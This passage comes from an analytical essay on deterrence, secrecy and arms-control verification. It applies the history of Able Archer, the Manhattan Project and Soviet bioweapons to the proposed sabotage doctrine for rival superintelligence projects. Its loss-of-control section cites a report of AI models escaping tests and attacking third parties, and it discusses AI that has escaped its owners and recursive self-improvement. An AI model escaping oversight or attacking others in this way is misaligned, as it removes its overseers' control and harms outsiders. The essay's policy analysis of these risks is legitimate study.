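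In November 1983, shortly before the first Pershings arrived, NATO held the Able Archer exercise, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the exercise's scenario, in which war began in Yemen, drew in the superpowers, and went badly for the West as Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway fell.

Many writers believe that Moscow feared the Able Archer exercise was cover for a real attack. Since 1981 the KGB had run a programme, Project RYaN, to look for signs of a surprise attack. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, passed on documents in which Soviet officials treated the exercise as a prelude to an attack. Meanwhile Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence chief in Europe, learned that Soviet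 air units had gone on alert, and chose not to respond. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says his decision may have prevented an accidental nuclear war.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects this account. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he found that Project RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Pact's observers watched the exercise calmly. The historian Nate Jones thinks the danger was real. In an exchange reprinted in *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017), he suggested that still-secret documents, including the fullest British intelligence report, might show that war was even more likely than people now know, but his opponent very much doubted it.

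The evidence for an alert is better than the evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first. Miles's archival sources reveal much more about what the Pact's intelligence services saw and did than about what Soviet leaders thought. But even a purely precautionary alert posed a problem for Perroots. Aircraft armed with nuclear bombs can be used to retaliate or to attack, and he had to guess which the Soviets intended. If he had recommended a matching alert, Soviet commanders would have had to make the same guess about American aircraft.

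The CIA's top officials made the error Butterfield described, dismissing the war scare for more than a year as propaganda meant to stir up anti-American feeling in Western Europe. Slate reports that Ronald Reagan took it seriously. He wrote in his diary that November that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in America intended one.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

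In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang applied deterrence to the race for advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate its rivals, and that everyone might die if the state lost control of the AI. They think rivals have reason to fear both outcomes and so would sabotage the project before it was complete. If every state expects sabotage, they argue, none will try to build superintelligence for its sole control.

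Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after being struck first. States would start by covertly sabotaging rivals' training runs. If that failed, they would escalate to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Under the proposal, states would also reduce the danger by telling each other what they would not tolerate, building data centres far from cities and eventually accepting inspections.

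Proponents of AI deterrence most want to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design their own successors without human help. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares sabotaging such a project to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and stresses that the sabotage would be pre-emption, not retaliation. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an earlier TIME article by the original proponents, was less clear, saying that destabilising projects "will provoke retaliation".

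### Seeing the bid in time

Neither the United States nor China can sabotage a project it does not know about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies would mostly count chips and data centres, while progress may come from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than its American competitors, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

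Even a state with perfect spies would have to decide when to act. AI systems already help with AI research, and their share of the work may grow gradually. If it rose by five percentage points every three months, no single rise would seem worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis adds that a ban on fully automated research would come very late, since the systems capable of such research would already exist. He also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

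Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could draw a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable".

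Vagueness does less harm in law because a judge can decide afterwards what was reasonable, but a government that suspects a recursion has to decide beforehand, and may have only weeks if the projections are wrong. Abecassis would instead draw the line at chip factories or at the concentration of compute in data centres. These are easier to see, but drawing the line there would delay many of AI's benefits along with its dangers.

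### Would sabotage work?

Stuxnet, the best-known act of computer sabotage, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI companies can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and their chips are spread over many sites. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has taken part in, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

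A delay may not help the side that is behind. Suppose one state needs 12 months to finish and its rival needs 18. If each sabotages the other and both work at half speed, they need 24 and 36 months. The leader still finishes first, and its rival then needs another 12 months instead of six. Sabotage gives diplomats time to negotiate, but it removes the lead only if it slows the leader more than its rival.

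Hendrycks and Khoja think it can do much more damage. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and states could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* mentions Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres that took American military systems offline, but interrupting a service is easier than ending a national research programme. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

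### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Rivals can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Most people also regard bombing a data centre as an act of war, but see training an AI model as normal business.

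RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised a different difficulty in 2025. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try. Suppose dominance is worth 1,000 points, the project costs 50, and sabotage would succeed nine times out of ten. Trying is still worth 50 points on average, while giving up is worth nothing. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter the attempt. Otherwise rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, and Abecassis warns that this turns denial into punishment, with a much higher risk of escalation.

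Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. It could push that state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend research money on protection. They doubt that a state which expected a strong response would keep going whatever the consequences. That may be true of cautious leaders, but it is less likely to be true of leaders who believe that their rival is about to win and will destroy them.

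American analysts are still considering the idea. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former national security official Jacob Stokes, considers how the United States might respond if China were about to build artificial general intelligence first. According to TechRadar, Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and describes missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning if America were ahead.

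### Escalation, and what to protect

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the proposal to become more dangerous as security improves. If AI projects could withstand hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. Arnold describes how fear could then escalate, with each side wanting to attack first because it suspects that the other will attack it once it seems close to superintelligence. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

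Hendrycks and Khoja say these critics are blaming the proposal for dangers that come from the race itself. Some research supports this. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma and end up sabotaging each other, although both would grow most by cooperating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. If states would attack each other's projects anyway, agreed limits and a gradual escalation ladder might prevent some of the worst mistakes. But a government that announces a doctrine of sabotage also gives its rivals a new reason to fear it.

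The deepest disagreement is over whether states should protect their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation that a rival is belligerent. But a state with no plans to dominate anyone would also protect its data centres if it feared sabotage. Mazarr recommends such protection for both countries, along with formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would give either side a reason to strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues that the United States should be able to withstand an AI-driven attack, whoever gets ahead. Mazarr's case is weaker if recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead within months, because protected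 data centres would then shield a state seeking that lead from sabotage.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that seems likely to give a rival dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Warning | Radar and satellites detect missiles | Spies have to judge research inside companies |
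| Identifying the attacker | Usually possible from the missiles' path | Often difficult after covert sabotage |
| Chance that the response works | Very high if enough weapons survive | Unknown, and it may only cause a delay |
| Effect of protecting one's own side | Reassures the rival if it protects only the means to retaliate | May alarm the rival, which can no longer stop the project |
| Loss of control | Weapons stay inert unless someone launches them | AI systems may act on their own |

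Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison unfair. They argue that deterrence does not require an identifiable saboteur, because a state will hesitate to start a project that somebody will probably wreck. Nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades, but they say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the main difference as a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of striking. A strike is worth making only if victory is worth more than

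*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than about 122. If the chance is 10 per cent, victory has to be worth more than 9,100. More destructive weapons also raise the threshold. In the paper's model of an AI race, *D* does not affect the decision. A state that waits does not make a catastrophe less likely, because its rival may go ahead and cause one, so it has no reason to hold back even if the catastrophe would be worse. Sabotage could give it a reason to, but only if it expected the sabotage to work.

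### Accidents and loss of control

Threats can influence deliberate decisions, but they don't deter accidents. *Beyond the shadow war*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, refers to disclosures that an automated military surveillance system had mistaken a Chinese container ship for a secret carrier of nuclear materials. Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in September 2026, blames military AI for a scare between the two nuclear powers. Stronger threats would not have corrected a false identification, and might have made officers less likely to doubt it.

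Loss of control is even harder to deter. MAIM might stop a reckless project if rivals found it in time, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to be alarmed by a recursion. But a government that believes its AI is under control will see the threat of sabotage as an attempt to hold the country back, and may hide the project or hurry to finish it. Once an AI system has escaped, threatening its former owner achieves nothing. TechRadar reports that American companies' models have frequently escaped from tests and attacked third parties. A foreign government attacked by such a model would have to work out whether anyone had ordered the attack. If nobody had, it would need the company's help to stop the model, and threatening to bomb the company's data centres would be unlikely to secure that help.

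## Secrecy as an answer

A state can also try to protect itself through secrecy. Governments keep secrets for at least three reasons: to keep a military advantage over a rival, to keep dangerous knowledge from third parties such as terrorists, and to hide their own weakness or intentions. Officials do not always say which reason they have in mind, and a good argument for one kind of secrecy may not justify another.

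In the 1960s the US Navy could follow Soviet missile submarines at sea. It kept this secret to protect a military advantage, since the Soviets could have made their submarines quieter if they had known. The reason to hide the recipe for a nerve agent is that a terrorist group might use it. Rival governments can agree on that reason, even when they already make nerve agents and so have no advantage to protect by hiding the recipe from each other.

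Hiding weakness can backfire even if nobody discovers it. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, writes that American intelligence expected several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1961. That year it found four, against about 40 American ones. By then the United States was building missiles in a hurry, so the bluff had left the Soviet Union further behind.

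Secrecy sometimes calms a rivalry. According to an article in War on the Rocks, governments may conceal evidence of another country's weapons programme to avoid alarming that country's neighbours. American officials have avoided publicly confirming that Israel has nuclear weapons since 1969, which makes it easier for Arab governments not to respond.

### Conceal or reveal

Some military capabilities, such as a way into an air-defence network, stop working once the enemy learns about them, unlike a new tank. But a weapon cannot deter a rival that does not know it exists. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told anyone. A government that only claims to have a secret capability may not be believed, and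 one that proves it may show the rival what to fix.

Green and Long suggest that a state deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask how easily its rival could counter it, and whether the state has anything else that does the same job. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to change their procedures quickly. East German intelligence reported an American programme called Canopy Wing for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to hide it.

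An example with invented numbers shows how the two questions interact. Suppose a war would cost a state 100 points, or 60 if it can use a secret weapon, and the chance of war is 10 per cent. If the state keeps the weapon hidden, its expected loss is 6. Revealing the weapon cuts the chance of war to 8 per cent and the expected loss to 4.8. But if the rival then finds a countermeasure, the weapon is useless, the chance of war returns to 10 per cent, and the expected loss rises to 10. The state should therefore reveal the weapon only if the chance of a countermeasure is below about 23 per cent. If it has a second weapon that works just as well, a countermeasure to the first only brings the expected loss back to 6, so the state loses nothing by revealing the first.

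Green and Long later applied this reasoning to long peacetime rivalries in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). In such rivalries, impressing rivals and allies may be worth some loss of effectiveness in war. A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of a navy that shows it can hit ships at a certain distance but keeps the missile's technical details secret. He adds that a weapon kept completely secret may fail in battle because its crews have never practised with it under realistic conditions.

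Secrecy also makes it harder for a government to judge its own capabilities. Green and Long describe classified American wargames in which many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes and have to trust that these weapons, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust", will work.

### Deliberate ambiguity

Some states keep their rivals uncertain about whether they have weapons of mass destruction. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein refused to remove all doubt about his weapons after he no longer had them. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that such ambiguity can discourage a weak state from arming, although most people assume that it is dangerous and that inspections would make everyone safer.

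In the model, a big power faces a small state that may or may not build advanced weapons. The big power's leader may be a dove who never attacks, a hawk who always attacks, or an opportunist who attacks if the small state is probably unarmed. Suppose the chances of each are 50, 10 and 40 per cent respectively, and the small state loses 100 points if it is attacked while unarmed and 60 if it is attacked while armed. It also loses 12 points if it builds the weapons, whether or not it is attacked.

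With perfect inspections, a small state that stays unarmed faces attack by hawks and opportunists and loses 50 points on average. If it arms, only hawks attack and its total loss is 18 points, so it always arms. Without inspections, nobody can see the weapons, so building them does not change the chance of an attack. Building them takes 12 points and saves 40 if an attack comes, so it is worthwhile when the chance of attack is at least 30 per cent. If opportunists vary evenly in how much risk they accept, the small state arms half the time and half the opportunists attack.

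Ambiguity therefore halves the chance that the big power faces an armed opponent. But the small state loses 30 points on average instead of 18, because some opportunists attack without knowing whether it is armed, and half of those face an armed state. Ambiguity is useful here only because the big power cannot credibly promise to leave an unarmed state alone. If it could, the small state could admit inspectors and save its money.

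A state with several enemies has a further reason to be vague about its military strength. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) considers a country with one neighbour that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack first if the country seemed to be growing strong.

### An AI system for cyber operations

A state with an AI system that finds flaws in a rival's networks and breaks in through them has to hide any particular flaw it plans to use, but the general ability to find flaws is much harder to counter. The state could therefore demonstrate that ability on other software and say nothing about its rival's networks. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a public contest in which AI systems found and repaired flaws in software. DARPA wanted to improve defences, but foreign governments could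 also learn from the contest what such systems can do.

A demonstration might deter a rival from a cyberattack, but it could also convince the rival that its nuclear command was no longer safe. Secrecy does not reliably avoid this danger. The Soviet bloc evidently heard about Canopy Wing, since the reports come from its spies. A government that discovers such a programme by itself will probably assume the worst about how advanced it is.

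Ambiguity would do less to discourage a government from building an AI system for cyber operations than it does to discourage arming in Baliga and Sjöström's model. They assume that an ordinary small state gets no benefit from its weapons unless someone attacks it. An AI system that breaks into networks can steal secrets every day, so a government has reason to build one whether or not it fears an attack.

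### The race with Germany

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists knew what he knew. They did know a bomb was possible, but at about the same time German leaders decided not to build one. Belfield says the leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

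By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not rely on this while any real doubt remained. Allied investigators who followed the troops into Europe searched laboratories and interviewed scientists, and in November 1944 they concluded that Germany had no bomb. The American project did not slow down, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave.

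Belfield thinks fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That is a guess, but Congress probably would not have paid for the project without the war. Compton's fear was reasonable in 1942, since German chemists had discovered fission and the Allies had almost no information about the German program. Still treating the project as a race in 1944, when the evidence suggested it was not one, is harder to defend.

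In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) writes that much of the American secrecy was meant to keep Germany from learning about the project. He warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that the secrecy worked, because German officials might have heard of the project and not believed it. The secrecy did not keep out the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission. He took this as a sign that somebody was building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942.

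### Bohr's argument for openness

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped to Britain in 1943 and joined the Allied atomic bomb project. He soon came to believe that its secrecy would cause an arms race after the war. *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) explains that Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that the three governments could negotiate international control.

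Bohr argued in a July 1944 memorandum to President Roosevelt that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He later published the memorandum in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He thought that preventing a race prepared in secret would require governments to open their industries and military preparations to each other, which they would accept only in return for a guarantee of common security. He also thought inspection could work, because making the explosive material required large and distinctive plants. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that if the Allies waited until their preparations were far advanced, their offer would look like coercion.

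Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and hardly let him speak. Roosevelt was friendly when they met in August, but weeks later he and Churchill agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated and to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote that Bohr "ought to be confined".

The Allies would have lost little by taking Bohr's first step, which was to tell Stalin that the project existed without explaining how to build a bomb. Stalin already knew about the project. When President Truman finally mentioned a powerful new weapon to him in July 1945, Truman did not say that it was atomic and offered no talks about controlling it. This secrecy hid almost nothing from Stalin and gave him another reason to be suspicious. Even if the Allies had been more open, he might still have refused foreign inspectors. Belfield blames the failure of the early plans for international control on both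 Stalin's distrust and American lack of interest.

Bohr continued to argue for an "open world" and refused to join campaigns that called for abolishing nuclear weapons without first opening up information. The Soviet Union came closer to what he wanted four decades later. Between 1986 and 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov opened Soviet nuclear and missile-defence programmes to outside scrutiny, according to an abstract by the physicist Frank von Hippel for the Open World Conference (2025). Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, and Velikhov probably could not have done this under Stalin.

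### The Soviet biological programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Inspectors might have detected the expansion, but the treaty did not provide for any.

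Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked under civilian cover. Many belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

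In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. According to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials chose to continue the cover-up after he defected. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he claims that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Outsiders have never been able to check those figures because Russia has not opened its military biological laboratories.

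Historians disagree about how far Soviet leaders acted out of fear that the Americans were cheating. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, think this false belief at least led officials to produce more anthrax. American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. In the late 1960s the United States fed the Soviet Union false hints of a secret germ programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their book.

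The Soviet programme began in the 1920s, well before the American one, so fear of American cheating cannot explain why it existed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says that new biotechnologies, especially the ability to combine DNA from different organisms, drove the expansion of the 1970s. Soviet scientists who wanted money for genetics had good reason to emphasise its military value. An American threat would have helped them make the case, and officials had little reason to question it. Fear of American cheating therefore probably made the programme larger.

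The false hints show why deception is a risky strategy. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses revealing just enough about a weapon that a rival wastes money on defences against it. The Soviets seem to have responded to the hints by spending some of their money on anthrax weapons rather than defences. Their own arsenal had little deterrent value because they kept it secret from the United States. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people knew how to make these weapons and many were out of work, leaving their knowledge available to anyone who could pay for it.

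### Secrecy in frontier AI

An AI company's most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief with enough chips could run the model without paying to train it, or retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want companies to protect model weights from terrorists, while many American officials also want to keep them from China. These aims require different levels of security. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. The company designed the measures to stop criminals and similar attackers, but not the most capable foreign intelligence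 services. Such measures may keep a model from terrorists but do little to preserve a lead over China.

Rivals could still learn from a model's answers even if its weights were perfectly protected. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and train their own. Other developers publish their weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to do the same, partly so that other countries would build on American technology. Publication lets outsiders examine a model, but the developer cannot recall the weights if someone later finds a danger. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber operations, and judged that even this version was below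 the company's threshold for high risk.

The case for withholding help with biological weapons is strong because it does not depend on keeping ahead of anyone. China's government has its own microbiologists and loses little if an American chatbot refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The American and Chinese governments are both safer if terrorists cannot find out.

Cyber capabilities are a harder case, because a list of software flaws is valuable to governments as well as criminals. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and gave it to a limited group of mostly American organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws first. This probably made widely used software safer for everyone. But a Chinese official could also see that a group of American companies had early knowledge of flaws in software that China uses, and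 could not rule out that some of it would reach American intelligence.

Closed projects can cause wider fear because rivals have to guess what is inside them. Hendrycks and his colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because it could provoke China. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI for scientific research, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission's stated aims include energy and medicine, but the Manhattan Project was a secret programme that built a weapon. Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to point out that a race may not exist. Belfield warned in 2022 that Americans might start a costly sprint because they wrongly believed China had started one, and advised experts to be careful when officials emphasise secrecy.

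Supporters of a state-run project can answer that model weights are easy to steal from companies and that a government could protect them better. A government could do that and still announce the project's size, purpose and safety rules, much as Bohr wanted the Allies to disclose the bomb's existence without its design. But a rival would be hard to convince. Soviet officials did not believe Nixon when he truthfully announced that the United States was ending its biological weapons programme.

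## Transparency, verification and their cost to security

Soviet officials might have believed Nixon if he had let them visit any American laboratory they liked. In principle, any state can prove in this way that it is not arming. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why so few do. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because inspections could make cheating visible.

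Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It can make the inspected state less safe, because information that proves compliance may also expose military weaknesses. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. This problem is called the transparency–security trade-off.

### When no level of inspection is acceptable

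In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and another monitors it. The monitoring state offers concessions in return for restraint. The other state can accept them and keep its promise, or accept them and secretly try to arm. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. The monitoring state always learns of a success, but notices a failed attempt only with probability *τ*. If it discovers cheating, it withdraws its concessions, and an arms race or a war may follow. A deal can deter cheating only if

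*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *P*) − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race, which is also the largest reward the monitoring state can offer. *W* is what the arming state would have if it succeeded, and *P* is what it would have after being caught. The discount factor *δ* is slightly below 1 because payoffs in the next period count for a little less. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. Coe and Vaynman call the need for a high enough *τ* the transparency requirement. Satellites and spies sometimes provide enough transparency on their own. Otherwise the arming state has to let inspectors in.

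In an example with invented numbers, peace is worth 10 points to the two states together. An arms race would leave the monitoring state with 6 points and the second state with 2, so *S* is 2. If the second state armed successfully, it would have 9 points instead of 2. Each attempt lowers its payoff by 0.18 points and succeeds one time in five, and *δ* is 0.9. The deal deters cheating if the monitoring state would notice at least half of all failed attempts.

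Inspections also increase what the monitoring state could get by breaking the deal and attacking. The inspected state can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 3.2 points in this example. A deal has to give each state at least as much as it could get by walking away. The states have 10 points to share, so the security requirement is that the inspectors' information must not raise the value of attacking from 6 points to more than 6.8.

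The table shows what happens if satellites alone would catch 20 per cent of failed attempts and inspections would catch more, but the other state loses every point that the monitoring state gains from the inspectors' information.

| Value of attacking gained with each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the inspected state can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
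|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 54% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 60% | 60% | Only just |
| 0.3 | 68% | 47% | No |

The level of detection needed rises down the table because a state that could do well by attacking has less reason to offer concessions. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that the result is similar when both states can arm. In that case, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent an agreement.

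Under the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections gave away nothing useful, however tempting the weapon. Coe and Vaynman reason that a state with perfect monitoring would learn of a violation at once and respond as quickly as it would have done without a deal. This seems too optimistic, because a state that has closed its factories and dismissed its engineers under an agreement will need longer to respond to a breakout (a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a decisive lead). Even if it sees the breakout immediately, it may miss the response window, the period in which a response would still be in time.

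### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy its WMD. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, so the United States could not rely on satellites and spies. By 1996 Iraq had suspended these programmes, but it kept obstructing some inspections. American officials took this as proof that Iraq had something to hide.

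Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors to protect himself. Nearly all the obstructed visits involved sensitive sites such as his palaces or the offices of a security service that concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Koblentz found no evidence for the view, held by many writers, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

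Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off between transparency and security there would have been no Iraq War in 2003, which goes further than their evidence. In late 2002 Iraq let a new team of inspectors into presidential palaces, and the United States invaded the following March before they had finished. By then the American government wanted to remove Saddam as well as his weapons, so he had little reason to expect that it would leave him alone once it was sure he had disarmed.

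Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Allied inspectors in Germany had shown after the First World War that close supervision could work, and France wanted the same supervision under any wider agreement.

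Britain refused inspections because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers worried that France, their ally, might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

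Jervis's theory suggests another explanation, that governments chose to limit offensive weapons. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions they read. The delegates argued about which weapons were offensive, but each government tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

A 1951 CIA study warned that more frequent and thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. Soviet negotiators rejected compulsory inspections under a nuclear test ban, calling them espionage. The Soviet Union did not oppose inspection on principle, since in 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, which would reveal nothing on Soviet territory. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow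 would refuse.

The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s show how negotiators can ease the trade-off between transparency and security. These missiles were carried on vehicles and could avoid detection by satellites. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to study American stealth technology and radar. They later proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

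The sensor was only part of the reason. Coe and Vaynman also report that Soviet leaders had come to think their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The secrets that inspectors could find were much the same as in 1983, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government was less worried about revealing them. The trade-off's apparent severity therefore depends partly on politics, so it is hard to treat the trade-off as a separate cause. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off played some part in all of them, but nobody knows how much of that spending it caused.

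### Which technologies inspectors can check

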